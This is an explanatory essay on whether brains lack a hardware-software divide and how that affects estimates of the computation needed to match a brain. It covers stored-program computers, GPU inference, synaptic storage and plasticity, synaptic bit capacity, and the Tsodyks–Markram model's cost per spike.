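# The absence of a hardware-software divide in brains and its effect on compute comparisons

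## What does it mean to say that a brain has no hardware-software divide?

A digital computer's hardware is the physical machine that carries out operations. Its software is a description of what to compute, which people can store, copy and run on more than one machine. Brains do not seem to have this division, and nobody has ever loaded a skill into a brain from a file or copied one out. The connections between brain cells hold what an animal has learned and also help to process each new signal, and they change as signals pass through them.

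Whether a brain has separate hardware and software matters when estimating how powerful a computer would have to be to do what a human brain does. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) thought it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations per second would be enough, given the right software. That figure describes only the hardware and assumes that the software can be supplied separately. This is routine for computers, but it is much less clear what the hardware and software of a brain would each be. Whether the comparison still works depends on what "no hardware-software divide" means, and the phrase covers at least three different claims.

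### The stored-program computer

In some early computers, the program was part of the machine. The mathematician John von Neumann (1958), in *The Computer & the Brain*, called this arrangement plugged control. The program was the pattern of electrical connections that the user plugged in between the machine's units, so the user had to change the connections to set up a new problem.

Memory-stored control replaced the plugs with instructions, which von Neumann called orders. An instruction is physically the same thing as a number, a string of digits stored at a numbered place (an address) in the memory. It contains the code number of a basic operation, the addresses of its inputs, and the address for its result. The processor, the part that does arithmetic and logic, fetches the instruction at address X, carries it out, and goes on to X + 1 unless the instruction sends it to a different address.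 That jump can depend on a condition, such as whether some number is negative. Von Neumann remarked that the plugged control points had been "real, physical objects", whereas the orders were "ideal entities". The user gives the machine a new problem by loading new digits. Lecture slides from Imperial College London date the first run of such a program to 21 June 1948, on an experimental machine in Manchester nicknamed Baby.

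A processor's instruction set is the set of instructions it can carry out, with the code number for each. A programmer has to know which code number means "add" but not how the circuits do the adding, so two processors with quite different circuits will run the same program if they share an instruction set. Alan Turing showed in 1937 that suitable instructions can make one computing machine behave as if it were another, so a program can run even on a machine with a different instruction set. Von Neumann described how the imitating machine examines each order written for the other machine, and then uses its own orders to do what the other machine would have done. The imitation takes extra time because one imitated order may require several real ones.

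A program is stored as data in memory, so other programs can modify, move or generate it, as the University of Vermont's *Stored program paradigm* points out. A program can also rewrite its own instructions as it runs. Von Neumann thought this ability very important, but programmers have since become less enthusiastic about it. Teaching notes from Northern Illinois University describe self-modifying code as hard to debug and no longer an advantage.

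The design has a drawback that John Backus named the "von Neumann bottleneck" in his 1977 Turing Award lecture, *Can Programming Be Liberated from the von Neumann Style?*, and the name stuck. He described a computer as a processor, a store, and a tube between them that carries one word (a fixed-size unit of data) at a time. The purpose of a program is to make some large change in the store, and the machine has to do this by "pumping single words back and forth through the von Neumann bottleneck" (reprinted in Wordyard, 2007). *Function-level computing* (Backus, 1982) added that the bottleneck blocks parallel operation, because the machine handles one word at a time even when thousands of words need the same treatment.

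The von Neumann bottleneck is distinct from the hardware-software divide, though both are associated with von Neumann's name. Some computers use the Harvard architecture, which keeps instructions and data in separate memories, and modern processors do something similar in the small, fast memories closest to the arithmetic units. This changes how instructions and data move between memory and processor, but the machines still run programs that can be copied.

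### How a graphics processor runs a neural network

*Random Remarks on "Can programming be liberated from the von Neumann style?"* (1978), a set of comments in the files of the AI researcher John McCarthy, objected that Backus's new style of programming would not solve the von Neumann bottleneck and that parallelism would. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most large neural networks, rely on parallelism. They have thousands of arithmetic units working at once, but still keep their memory separate from those units.

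An artificial neural network is mostly a large collection of numbers, the weights, arranged in layers. A layer receives a list of numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$ (the activations of the layer before) and computes, for each of its own units $i$,

$$y_i = f\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j\Big)$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight from unit $j$ to unit $i$, and $f$ is some simple function, such as one that turns negative results into zero. The GPU's memory holds the code for this procedure, the weights and the activations. To compute a layer, the chip brings weights and activations to the arithmetic units, which multiply and add, and then the results become the activations for the next layer.

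Each of those multiplications and additions is a floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one arithmetic operation on two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation, with digits and an exponent. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. A V100, the GPU that Carlsmith used as a yardstick in 2020, runs at about $10^{14}$ FLOP/s.

A layer with a million weights needs about two million FLOP to process one input, because each weight takes one multiplication and one addition. The chip must also fetch all million weights from memory, and its arithmetic units may well sit idle while they wait. Engineers reduce this waiting by processing many inputs together. With a batch of a hundred, each fetched weight is used for two hundred operations instead of two. The FLOP per input stay the same, but the memory traffic per input falls. This is one reason why a FLOP/s figure alone is a poor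 guide to how fast a machine will run a given network.

During training, a learning procedure adjusts a model's weights using examples. Inference, when the model is used, normally leaves them unchanged. Carlsmith counts trained models as software along with hand-written programs. This makes sense because the weights are a file, and a second GPU with the same file and code computes the same function, up to small rounding differences.

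### Neurons, spikes and synapses

The human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals, and roughly as many cells of other types. A typical neuron has a cell body, a set of branches called dendrites that receive most of the incoming signals, and a long projection called the axon that carries signals away. The neuron's membrane keeps different concentrations of charged atoms (ions) inside and outside, which maintains a voltage across it. If the voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions rush in, and a brief electrical pulse called a spike travels down the axon.

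At the end of the axon, the spike reaches synapses, the junctions with other cells. The spike lets in calcium, which can cause small sacs to release chemicals called neurotransmitters into the gap between the cells. These chemicals bind to receptors on the receiving neuron and move its voltage towards or away from its threshold. Carlsmith calls the arrival of one spike at one synapse a "spike through synapse", and estimates of brain computation usually count these events.

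Synapses differ in how strongly they affect the receiving cell. Modellers summarise the expected size of the effect in a single number, the synaptic weight, which corresponds to $w_{ij}$ in an artificial network. Unlike the weights in a GPU's memory during inference, a synaptic weight changes with the recent and older activity of the two neurons it connects. Neuroscientists call these changes synaptic plasticity. This sketch omits, among other things, chemicals that act on whole groups of neurons, direct electrical junctions between cells, and any contribution from non-neuronal cells. Neuroscientists have not settled how much of this a model must include.

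### Three claims in one slogan

With both machines on the table, the slogan splits up as follows.

- Co-location: a brain stores information in the same physical place where it processes it. Adam Marblestone, one of the experts whom Carlsmith consulted, made this point about long-term memory, and suggested that a standard von Neumann machine might face significant overhead because it lacks the arrangement.
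- Learning while running: the ordinary operation of a brain changes its stored parameters.
- Lack of separability: nobody can move a brain's program to another machine, or give the brain a different program.

Brains may well have all three properties, but none of them implies either of the others, as ordinary devices show.

A machine can store and process information in the same place and still have separate hardware and software. For example, an engineer can fill an erasable read-only memory chip with a table of sines, so that an angle goes in as an address and its sine comes out. The chip computes the sine just by looking up the stored value, so storage and processing happen in the same place. But using the chip doesn't change the table, and the engineer can copy the table to a second chip, then erase the first and use it for something else. Backus described a much larger example, a computer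 that Gyula Magó was designing at the University of North Carolina with perhaps a million small cells. The cells at the base would both store and process data, and users could still load whatever program they liked.

A spam filter on a laptop can learn while it runs, updating its stored word counts each time its owner marks a message as junk. But the counts are still held in memory separate from the processor, and the owner can copy the file to a new laptop and keep using the filter there.

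An analog circuit, which computes with continuous voltages, can illustrate lack of separability. Suppose a technician tunes one by hand, turning small screws until the output is right. The screw positions compensate for the quirks of that circuit's components, so the same positions give wrong answers on the next circuit off the production line. Nothing changes during use. The screws are in the signal's path, so the circuit is also co-located, but co-location is easy to remove by storing the settings as numbers in a separate memory chip that feeds them to the circuit. The settings would still work only for that circuit.

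| System | Stores where it processes | Changes in ordinary use | Program can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasable memory chip with a sine table | yes | no | yes |
| Spam filter on a laptop | no | yes | yes |
| Hand-tuned analog circuit, settings in separate memory | no | no | no |
| GPU running a trained network | no | normally no | yes |
| Brain | yes | yes | not so far |

A program in wiring can be separated from it if someone can read the wiring and set up other wiring that behaves the same way. Plugged computers, for example, had their programs in their wiring. Von Neumann pointed out that a sequence of digits can describe the complete state of the plugging, that the machine's memory can hold several such sequences, and that relays can then reset the plugs to match any of them. Nobody can do this for brains today. The fact that a brain's knowledge lies in its wiring does not settle whether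 this is a limit of present tools or something deeper.

The three claims also affect different parts of a compute comparison. Co-location does not change the number of operations. A machine that stores its weights beside its arithmetic units can perform the same FLOP as one that fetches them from elsewhere. But the machine that fetches them needs enough memory bandwidth, the rate at which bytes can move between memory and processor, or its arithmetic units sit idle. Carlsmith assumed that such resources were adequate, and warned that his figures therefore could not show which actual computers would match a brain.

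A brain learns while it runs, which affects what an estimate of its computation should include. Machine learning researchers count the computation used to train a network separately from the computation used to run it, called inference. ResNet-152, an image classifier, uses about $10^{10}$ FLOP to classify one image and took about $10^{19}$ to train, a billion times as many, according to figures that Carlsmith cites. In a brain, the same tissue does both at the same time. Someone who estimates the brain's computation has to decide whether to count only the signal that crosses a synapse or also the lasting change that the signal causes, and then whether to compare the total with a network's inference or its training.

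Whether software can be separated from hardware affects how learning can be copied and how detailed a simulation must be. A company can train a network once and run it on a thousand machines. If what a brain has learned cannot leave that brain, a condition Geoffrey Hinton calls mortal computation, every new brain has to learn for itself. Someone simulating a computer can usually work at the level of its instructions and ignore its transistors, because the instruction set defines the boundary between program and machine. No equivalent specification exists for the brain, so a modeller has to judge which channels, chemicals and cell types to include, and more detailed models generally need more operations.

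### Von Neumann on the brain's unknown memory

Von Neumann made an early and careful comparison of the brain and the computer in *The Computer & the Brain*, which Yale published after his death. Understanding Society's *Von Neumann on the brain* collects the book's figures. The brain had about $10^{10}$ neurons, compared with some $10^4$ active components in a computer. A neuron took about 5 milliseconds to act, compared with about a thousandth of a millisecond for a vacuum tube. Von Neumann put the nervous system's numerical precision at two or three decimal places, while computers worked to ten or twelve. He warned that the neuron count might understate the brain's active components. If a cell responds to particular combinations of its synapses, he argued, the synapse is the unit to count, which could raise the total by a factor of 10 to 100.

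Von Neumann was confident that the nervous system had a memory, chiefly because every computer built by then had needed one. He had no idea where it was, and compared this ignorance to that of the Greeks who placed the mind in the diaphragm. To get a rough size, he assumed that each of $10^{10}$ nerve cells takes in 14 bits per second, and that nothing is forgotten over a life of $2 \times 10^9$ seconds. On these assumptions, the memory would have to hold $2.8 \times 10^{20}$ bits, compared with $10^5$ to $10^6$ in a computer of the time. Both assumptions push the number up, so it is better read as an upper bound than as an estimate.

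His experience with computers inclined him to look for a separate memory organ. Building memory from active components took a great many of them. ENIAC, an early electronic computer, had 22,000 vacuum tubes but could hold only a few dozen ten-digit numbers in its fastest memory. Later machines used different parts for storage, and he thought it unlikely that the brain's memory relied mainly on loops of nerve cells that keep one another active. But he also listed a suggestion from others that required no separate organ. Frequent use of a nerve cell might lower its threshold, so that memory would lie in the changing conditions under which cells respond. "It is certainly a possibility," he wrote, but he declined to discuss it. He then described a more drastic version, in which the connections between cells grow stronger with use and weaker with neglect.

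## How does a synapse store, process and learn in one place?

The last possibility von Neumann described, that connections between nerve cells strengthen with use, is now the standard account of long-term memory. The anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal had already placed memory at the synapses in 1894, as Samavat, Bartol and colleagues recount in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (2024). If this account is right, there was no separate memory organ for von Neumann to find, because the synapses that store memories also pass signals from cell to cell.

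### One spike crossing a synapse

The best-studied synapses join the end of an axon to a dendritic spine, a tiny knob on a dendrite of the receiving neuron. At these synapses, the axon stores neurotransmitter, usually glutamate, in sacs called vesicles. A few vesicles sit docked against the membrane, ready for release when a spike arrives.

1. The change in voltage opens calcium channels at the end of the axon, and calcium flows in.
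2. The calcium can make a docked vesicle fuse with the membrane and empty its glutamate into the gap. This is a matter of chance. The average probability of release ranges from less than 0.1 at some synapses to more than 0.9 at others, according to a textbook that Carlsmith cites.
3. The glutamate crosses the gap and binds to AMPA receptors, which are channels in the spine's membrane. They open and let positive ions in.
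4. The ions raise the voltage in the spine. Part of this change spreads to the cell body, where it adds to the effects of other synapses.

A common simple model of the average effect of a spike, the synaptic weight, is a product of three quantities:

$$w = n\,p\,q$$

Here $n$ is the number of docked vesicles, $p$ is the probability that a spike releases any given vesicle, and $q$ is the voltage change that one vesicle causes, which depends largely on the number of AMPA receptors. Suppose a synapse has 5 docked vesicles, a release probability of 0.2 and a $q$ of 0.3 millivolts. Its weight is then 5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.3 millivolts. If the spine gained enough receptors to double $q$, the weight would double too.

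The vesicles, release machinery and receptors of a synapse store its weight and also turn an incoming spike into a voltage change. The weight is not recorded anywhere else, so a synapse, unlike a graphics processor, does not have to fetch it. Samavat and colleagues describe the strength of a synapse as the stored information itself, which later transmission retrieves.

Retrieval is much noisier than reading a memory chip. At the synapse in the example, about a third of spikes release nothing ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$) and the others cause voltage changes of 0.3 millivolts, 0.6 millivolts or more, so the stored value shows up only in an average over many spikes. *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) also says that the strength of real synapses cannot be read from a single spike.

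The parts of a synapse also tend to vary together. Bartol and colleagues cite earlier measurements showing that large spines have more AMPA receptors, face more docked vesicles and have a higher release probability. Researchers can therefore estimate a synapse's strength from the size of its spine, which is visible under an electron microscope.

### How the strength changes

Long-term potentiation (LTP) is an increase in a synapse's strength, and long-term depression (LTD) is a decrease. Both can last for hours or more, unlike short-term plasticity, which fades within seconds or minutes.

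In the most studied form, the change begins at a second type of glutamate receptor on the spine, the NMDA receptor. At the neuron's resting voltage, a magnesium ion blocks the receptor's channel, so glutamate alone has little effect. The ion leaves only when the voltage in the spine rises. The receiving neuron's spikes can cause that rise, because they travel back up into the dendrites as well as down the axon. The channel therefore opens fully only if the sending cell has just released glutamate and the receiving cell is active too. This is why neuroscientists call the NMDA receptor a coincidence detector. *Presynaptic Ionotropic Receptors Controlling and Modulating the Rules for Spike Timing-Dependent Plasticity* describes this role in detail.

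An open NMDA receptor lets calcium into the spine, and the amount of calcium usually determines what happens next. A large, brief rise activates kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other proteins. One of them, CaMKII, acts on AMPA receptors so that each conducts more current, and the spine adds more AMPA receptors to its membrane. Both changes raise $q$. The spine's protein skeleton also rearranges, and the spine head grows. A smaller, longer rise in calcium activates phosphatases, enzymes that remove phosphate groups, and the spine then typically loses AMPA receptors and shrinks.

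Inglebert and Debanne (2021), in *Calcium and Spike Timing-Dependent Plasticity*, review the evidence that calcium controls LTP and LTD. A chemical that soaks up calcium in the receiving cell prevents both. Releasing calcium directly inside a cell produces LTP or LTD, depending on the amount. In one layer of the cortex, however, the same rise in calcium can lead to either. Some forms of LTD also do not need NMDA receptors on the receiving cell. Instead, the receiving cell releases molecules called endocannabinoids, which travel back to the axon and lower its release probability, so learning here changes $p$.

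Running and learning depend on partly different molecules, even though they share a spine less than a thousandth of a millimetre across. AMPA receptors carry most of the ordinary signal and NMDA receptors trigger most of the lasting change, so a drug that blocks NMDA receptors can prevent LTP while leaving much of the ordinary transmission intact.

Synapses do not learn entirely independently. An input normally too weak to cause LTP can cause it if a stronger input arrives at a neighbouring synapse within about an hour, according to work cited by Bartol and colleagues. In *Synaptic Modification by Correlated Activity*, Bi and Poo (2001) concluded from several such findings that changes can spread selectively to other synapses, contrary to the usual assumption that only the active synapse changes.

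### The spike-timing rule

Because the NMDA receptor responds to two events together, their order and timing should matter. Bi and Poo (1998), in *Synaptic Modifications in Cultured Hippocampal Neurons*, tested this on rat neurons growing in a dish, taken from the hippocampus, a region important for forming new memories. They paired spikes in a sending and a receiving neuron 60 times, once per second, and varied the interval between the two. The synapse grew stronger if the receiving neuron fired within about 20 milliseconds after the input, and weaker if it fired within about 20 milliseconds before.

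This pattern is spike-timing-dependent plasticity. In their 2001 review, Bi and Poo fitted it with two exponential curves:

$$\Delta W = \begin{cases} 0.777\, e^{-\Delta t/16.8} & \text{if } \Delta t > 0 \\ -0.273\, e^{\Delta t/33.7} & \text{if } \Delta t < 0 \end{cases}$$

$\Delta t$ is the time in milliseconds from the start of the synapse's voltage response to the peak of the receiving neuron's spike. $\Delta W$ is the fractional change in the synapse's current, measured 20 to 30 minutes after the 60 pairings.

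If a synapse produces a current of 100 picoamps and the receiving neuron fires 10 milliseconds after the input in each of the 60 pairings, the fractional change is $0.777 \times e^{-10/16.8} \approx 0.43$, so the current rises to about 143 picoamps. If the neuron fires 10 milliseconds before the input instead, the change is $-0.273 \times e^{-10/33.7} \approx -0.20$, and the current falls to about 80 picoamps. If each pairing multiplied the strength by the same factor, a single pairing would strengthen the synapse by about 0.6% in the first case and weaken it by about 0.4% in the second.

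The rule needs only the timing of two events that both reach the synapse, so no separate processor has to compute the update and write it back. But the numbers come from one preparation, and other synapses follow other rules. In a cerebellum-like structure of electric fish, the signs are reversed. Bi and Poo report that between certain cells in layer 4 of the rat cortex, two events close together in time weaken the synapse whichever comes first.

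More seriously, the rule may not hold under normal conditions in the brain. Most experiments on brain tissue have bathed it in fluid with 2 to 3 millimolar calcium, while the fluid around neurons in young rodents contains about 1.3 to 1.8. Inglebert and Debanne describe experiments that paired single spikes about once every three seconds at a well-studied hippocampal synapse, using different calcium concentrations. At 3 millimolar, the synapse followed the classic rule. At 1.8, pairing the spikes in either order weakened the synapse, and at 1.3 nothing changed. Experimenters could restore the classic rule by repeating the pairings 5 to 10 times per second, or by making the receiving neuron fire three or four spikes each time instead of one.

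How a synapse changes also depends on signals from elsewhere in the brain. For example, dopamine, a chemical involved in reward, can widen the time window for LTP, reduce the number of pairings needed, or produce LTP where LTD would otherwise occur. The formula therefore illustrates how a synapse can update itself, but it is unlikely to be a general law of learning.

### How many bits a synapse holds

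A synapse can store information only if its strength is set precisely, because nobody could infer anything about the past from random strengths. The ideal way to measure this precision is to compare two synapses with identical histories. Bartol and colleagues realised that brains contain such pairs, since one axon occasionally makes two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses receive the same incoming spikes and sit on nearly the same stretch of the receiving cell.

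The group used electron microscope images of thin slices to reconstruct a block of rat hippocampus measuring 6 × 6 × 5 micrometres. It contained 287 complete spines, including 10 usable pairs, and tissue from two other rats provided 7 more pairs. The spine heads within a pair were almost the same size, with a median coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of 0.083. When one axon contacted two different dendrites, the figure was 0.39 and the spines were no more alike than random ones, so a shared axon alone could not explain the match.

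The next step was to ask how many sizes a spine could have that an observer could tell apart. The largest spine heads had about 60 times the volume of the smallest. Bartol and colleagues imagined a row of bell curves covering this range, each with a coefficient of variation of 0.083. They spaced the curves so that an ideal observer would assign a spine to the right one of two neighbours 69% of the time, a standard threshold in perception research. Under these assumptions, each size is about 17% larger than the one before, and

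$$N = \frac{\log 60}{\log 1.17} \approx 26.$$

Choosing one of 26 options takes $\log_2 26 \approx 4.7$ bits. The group called this a lower bound, since measurement errors could make the pairs look less alike than they are.

This precision is surprising because synapses so often fail to respond to a spike. Bartol and colleagues suggested that a synapse sets its size by averaging over many spikes. If release is the only source of noise, reducing the variation to 0.083 takes $(1-p)/(p \times 0.083^2)$ spikes, where $p$ is the release probability. This is 145 spikes when $p$ is 0.5 and 1,306 when $p$ is 0.1, which would take about 2 and 22 minutes respectively at one spike per second. CaMKII is a plausible mechanism because it adds up calcium signals over minutes to hours.

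Samavat and colleagues, including three of the original authors, later found flaws in the method. It assumed that real spines filled the whole size range without gaps, and researchers chose how much the curves overlapped. It was also very sensitive to outliers. Adding one large spine from an older dataset raised the count from 26 sizes to 39.

Their replacement sorts all the spines by volume and puts the smallest into a bin, along with every spine that differs from it by less than a typical pair does. The next spine starts a new bin, and so on. This gave 24 sizes, with a standard error of 5.4, and the extra large spine raised the count only to 25. If all 24 sizes were equally common, each spine would hold $\log_2 24 \approx 4.59$ bits. The actual frequencies gave 4.1 bits.

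The two results are close, but both come from the same block of tissue, so they are hardly independent. The 2024 estimate of precision is based on 10 pairs from one rat. Capacity may also vary with location in the brain and with experience. The same group's *Long-Term Potentiation Produces a Sustained Expansion of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity* reports that capacity increased after LTP in another part of the hippocampus.

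Carlsmith lists lower estimates of 0.25, about 1, and 3 to 5 bits per synapse, and one paper suggesting that some synapses may have as few as two distinguishable strengths. Some of this disagreement is about what to count. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity* distinguishes what an ideal observer could learn by inspecting a synapse from what a network of neurons can store and reliably retrieve through its own spikes. Bartol and Samavat measured something close to the first quantity, but a brain can use only the second, which is probably smaller.

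### One event that changes what a cell responds to

The spike-timing rule needs dozens of pairings of spikes only milliseconds apart, but animals often learn from a single experience lasting seconds. A possible explanation comes from place cells, which are neurons in the hippocampus. Each fires when the animal is in a particular location, called the cell's place field. In 2017 Bittner, Magee and colleagues described a process that can create a place field in one go, and named it behavioural-timescale synaptic plasticity.

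The trigger is a plateau potential, a large and unusually long rise in voltage in the dendrites that lets in a lot of calcium. Input from the entorhinal cortex, a neighbouring region, helps produce it. A plateau alone does not change any synapse, but inputs active at the same time or several hundred milliseconds earlier become stronger, even if they did not make the cell fire, as *Synaptic memory and CaMKII* explains.

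Suppose a mouse is running along a track at 20 centimetres per second when a plateau occurs at the 100-centimetre mark. The inputs that gain strength include those that were active one second earlier, at 80 centimetres. On the next lap they can drive the cell by themselves, so it starts firing before the mouse reaches the 100-centimetre mark. A faster mouse covers more ground in the same time, so its new place field should be wider. *Entorhinal cortex directs learning-related changes in CA1 representations* reports this relationship between speed and width in mice. Silent cells in that study acquired place fields in a single lap. The fields appeared after about 23 laps on average, and the cells had been active at the same spot in only about one of those laps.

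A synapse must somehow keep a record of its recent activity until the plateau arrives. Cone and Shouval (2021), in *Behavioral Time Scale Plasticity of Place Fields*, model this record as an eligibility trace, a mark that incoming activity leaves at a synapse and that fades over seconds. The plateau converts whatever remains of the trace into a change in synaptic strength. Their model has one trace for strengthening and another for weakening, because the process can also modify existing place fields.

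Some of the evidence is causal. In *All-optical physiology resolves a synaptic basis for behavioral timescale plasticity*, Fan, Kim and colleagues (2023) used light to activate individual cells whenever a mouse reached a chosen place in a virtual environment, and the cells went on to represent that place stably. In *A critical role for CaMKII in behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023) studied mice with a mutation in CaMKII, an enzyme whose activity normally outlasts the calcium that switches it on. The mice had a profound deficit in this form of plasticity. CaMKII could therefore be part of the trace, although its role in ordinary LTP makes the result harder to interpret.

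Behavioural-timescale plasticity may differ less from the older timing rule than researchers often suggest. *The plasticity of pyramidal neurons in the behaving brain* contrasts the two because behavioural-timescale plasticity needs neither repetition nor matching activity in the sending and receiving cells. But Dembitskaya, Valtcheva and colleagues (2026) report in *Irregular and bursty neuronal firing extend spike-timing dependent plasticity window* that less regular firing, which is more like natural activity, extends the timing rule to behavioural timescales as well.

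This case is evidence both for and against co-location. The strengths and traces are stored at the synapses that will use them, but part of the signal to change the strengths comes from another brain region.

### Where else memories may lie

Synaptic strengths may not hold all of an animal's long-term memory. Few neuroscientists would dispute that some of it is also in the wiring, meaning which neurons have synapses with which others. Adult brains keep changing this wiring. In rodents, up to 15% of spines turn over per day in sensory cortex and about 5% in motor cortex, according to figures in *Hebbian Wiring Plasticity Generates Efficient Network Structures for Robust Inference*. If a new synapse could have formed with any of 1,000 cells, its location can store up to $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$ bits, about twice as much as its strength seems to hold.

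A 2015 experiment from Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory at MIT suggests that the wiring between neurons can preserve a memory without the usual strengthening of synapses. Mice learned to fear a cage and then received a drug that blocks the making of new proteins. They later behaved as if they had forgotten, and the cells that had been active during learning lacked the normal increase in synaptic strength. Yet when the experimenters activated those cells with light, the mice froze in fear. It is unclear how closely this artificial recall resembles normal remembering. Even if wiring stores the memory, storage and processing still share a location, because signals travel through the same connections that hold the information.

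Another candidate for memory storage is the ion channels that set a neuron's threshold, which was the first suggestion on von Neumann's list. When rabbits learn to blink at a tone that predicts a puff of air, some neurons in the hippocampus become easier to excite. The effect fades within about a week, while the rabbits remember for much longer, so it looks more like an aid to learning than a permanent store. Thresholds could also hold less information than synapses, because a neuron has thousands of synapses but only one overall threshold, although channels in separate dendritic branches could hold somewhat more. If these channels did store memories, storage would belong to the whole cell rather than the synapse, but it would still not be separate from processing, because the channels also help to process signals.

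The division of labour between the hippocampus and the cortex looks a little more like a computer's separate stores. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus on both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards he could form almost no lasting memories of new facts or events, but he kept many from years before. On the standard interpretation, the hippocampus learns quickly and the cortex gradually takes over storage. Others argue that vivid memories of events depend on the hippocampus no matter how old they are. Even on the standard view, the cortex differs from a disk because the tissue that stores memories also handles perception, language and planning.

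The proposal that would most undermine co-location is that memories are stored inside cells, in molecules such as RNA or in chemical marks on DNA. It appeals partly because synapses are unstable. *Energetics of stochastic BCM type synaptic plasticity and storing of accurate information* describes how the number of receptors on a spine fluctuates constantly, which would erase the synapse's stored strength if the cell did not spend energy to counter it. A more durable record inside the cell could help to restore that strength.

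The best-known evidence comes from David Glanzman's group at UCLA, which reported in 2018 that it had transferred a kind of memory between sea slugs. The researchers gave some slugs mild electric shocks, which made their defensive reflexes last longer, and injected RNA from these animals into untrained ones. The recipients' reflexes also lasted longer. Many neuroscientists remain doubtful, partly because a longer reflex is such a general change that RNA could produce it by making neurons easier to excite, without containing any record of the shocks. To store a specific memory, such as the layout of a maze, molecules in the cell body would also have to determine which of a neuron's thousands of synapses should be strong, and nobody has shown that they do.

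## Is short-term synaptic plasticity computation or learning?

Some changes in synapses fade within seconds or minutes. These short-term changes are hard to classify as either running a program or changing it. They alter the strength of a connection, as learning does, but they happen during nearly every burst of spikes and affect how the synapse transmits the next spike. Anyone estimating how much computation the brain does has to decide whether to treat them as computation or learning.

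### Why the next spike has a different effect

When two spikes reach a synapse in quick succession, the second often has a larger or smaller effect than the first. Neuroscientists call the increase facilitation and the decrease depression, which is much briefer than the long-term depression described earlier. In *Short-Term Synaptic Plasticity*, Zucker and Regehr (2002) report that the second response can be up to five times the size of the first. Facilitation often fades with a time constant of about 100 milliseconds, so about 37% of it remains after that time.

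The usual explanation for facilitation is that some of the calcium one spike lets into the axon is still there when the next spike arrives. Bernard Katz and Ricardo Miledi tested this at junctions between nerve and muscle. They bathed the tissue in calcium-free fluid and supplied calcium through a fine pipette at chosen moments. A spike that arrived without calcium released no neurotransmitter and did not facilitate release by the next spike. In many later experiments, loading the axon's end with a calcium-binding chemical reduced facilitation.

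The leftover calcium probably does more than add to the calcium that enters with the next spike. Zucker and Regehr calculate that this addition would have only a small effect. Near an open channel, calcium reaches about 20 micromolar during a spike, while the leftover amounts to about 1 micromolar. Release grows with roughly the fourth power of the concentration, so the leftover calcium should increase release by a factor of about $(21/20)^4 \approx 1.2$, but real synapses can show a tenfold increase. The leftover calcium therefore seems to act at a different binding site from the one that triggers release.

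Depression usually comes from a shortage of vesicles. If a spike uses half of the vesicles ready for release, the next spike has only half as many available until the axon replaces them. Receptors on the receiving cell can also become less responsive after long exposure to the neurotransmitter. Facilitation and depression seem to coexist at synapses, and Abbott and Regehr (2004) explain in *Synaptic computation* that the balance depends largely on the initial release probability. A synapse with a high probability uses up its vesicles quickly and mostly depresses, while one with a low probability keeps enough vesicles for facilitation to dominate.

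### The Tsodyks–Markram model

A widely used model captures both effects with two variables. Misha Tsodyks and Henry Markram first developed it for depression, and Tsodyks, Pawelzik and Markram (1998), in *Neural Networks with Dynamic Synapses*, extended it to facilitation. The model gives each synapse a limited stock of resources. $R$ is the fraction of the stock available when a spike arrives, $u$ is the fraction of the available part that the spike uses, and $A$ is the response that the synapse would produce if it used everything at once. The response to a spike is then

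$$A \cdot u \cdot R.$$

If the next spike arrives after an interval $\Delta t$, the new values are

$$u_{\text{next}} = U + u(1-U)\,e^{-\Delta t/\tau_f}$$

$$R_{\text{next}} = 1 - \big(1 - R(1-u)\big)\,e^{-\Delta t/\tau_d}.$$

A rested synapse starts with $u = U$ and $R = 1$. Each spike raises $u$, which then decays back toward $U$ with time constant $\tau_f$. Each spike also reduces $R$ to $R(1-u)$, and $R$ then recovers toward 1 with time constant $\tau_d$. In the earlier formula $w = npq$, $u$ roughly corresponds to the release probability $p$, and $R$ to the share of docking sites that hold a vesicle. The equation for $R$ is misprinted in a 1998 paper by Markram, Wang and Tsodyks. *Computing the Optimally Fitted Spike Train for a Synapse* (Natschläger and Maass, 2001) corrects it.

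Tsodyks and colleagues simulated a depressing synapse with $U = 0.5$ and $\tau_d = 800$ milliseconds. It has no facilitation, so $u$ stays at 0.5. Suppose spikes arrive 20 times per second, or every 50 milliseconds. The first spike produces a response of 0.50$A$ and leaves half the stock. By the second spike, the missing fraction has shrunk to $0.5 \times e^{-50/800} \approx 0.47$, so $R$ is 0.53 and the response is 0.27$A$. The same steps give 0.15$A$ for the third spike. Their facilitating synapse, with $U = 0.03$, $\tau_f = 530$ and $\tau_d = 130$ milliseconds, responds differently to the same spikes.

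| Spike | Depressing synapse (fraction of $A$) | Facilitating synapse (fraction of $A$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.030 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.055 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.076 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.092 |
| After many | 0.06 | 0.17 |

The model describes what a synapse does but does not specify the cause. *High Bandwidth Synaptic Communication and Frequency Tracking in Human Neocortex* fits the depressing version of the model to recordings and explicitly treats the resources as generic, so $R$ could stand for vesicles or responsive receptors. Like the formula for $w$, the equations predict only an average.

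A simulated synapse with a fixed weight needs about one operation per spike, to add the weight to the receiving neuron's input. The dynamic synapse has four parameters ($A$, $U$, $\tau_f$ and $\tau_d$) instead of one weight, and the simulator must also store two state variables, $u$ and $R$, and the time of the last spike. If the program computes $1-U$ in advance, each spike requires the following work.

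| Step | Operations |
|---|---|
| Find $\Delta t$ and divide it by each time constant | 3 |
| Compute the two exponentials | 2 exponentials |
| Update $u$ | 3 |
| Update $R$ | 5 |
| Multiply $A \cdot u \cdot R$ and add the result to the neuron's input | 3 |

This makes 14 simple operations and two exponentials. If an exponential takes about 10 FLOP, the total is about 34 FLOP per spike, roughly thirty times as many as a fixed weight requires. How the simulator handles time can matter even more. A simulator that updates every synapse each millisecond can store the decay factors and avoid exponentials, but it performs about three operations per synapse a thousand times per second, whether or not a spike arrives. For a synapse that receives one spike per second, this is about 3,000 FLOP/s instead of 34.

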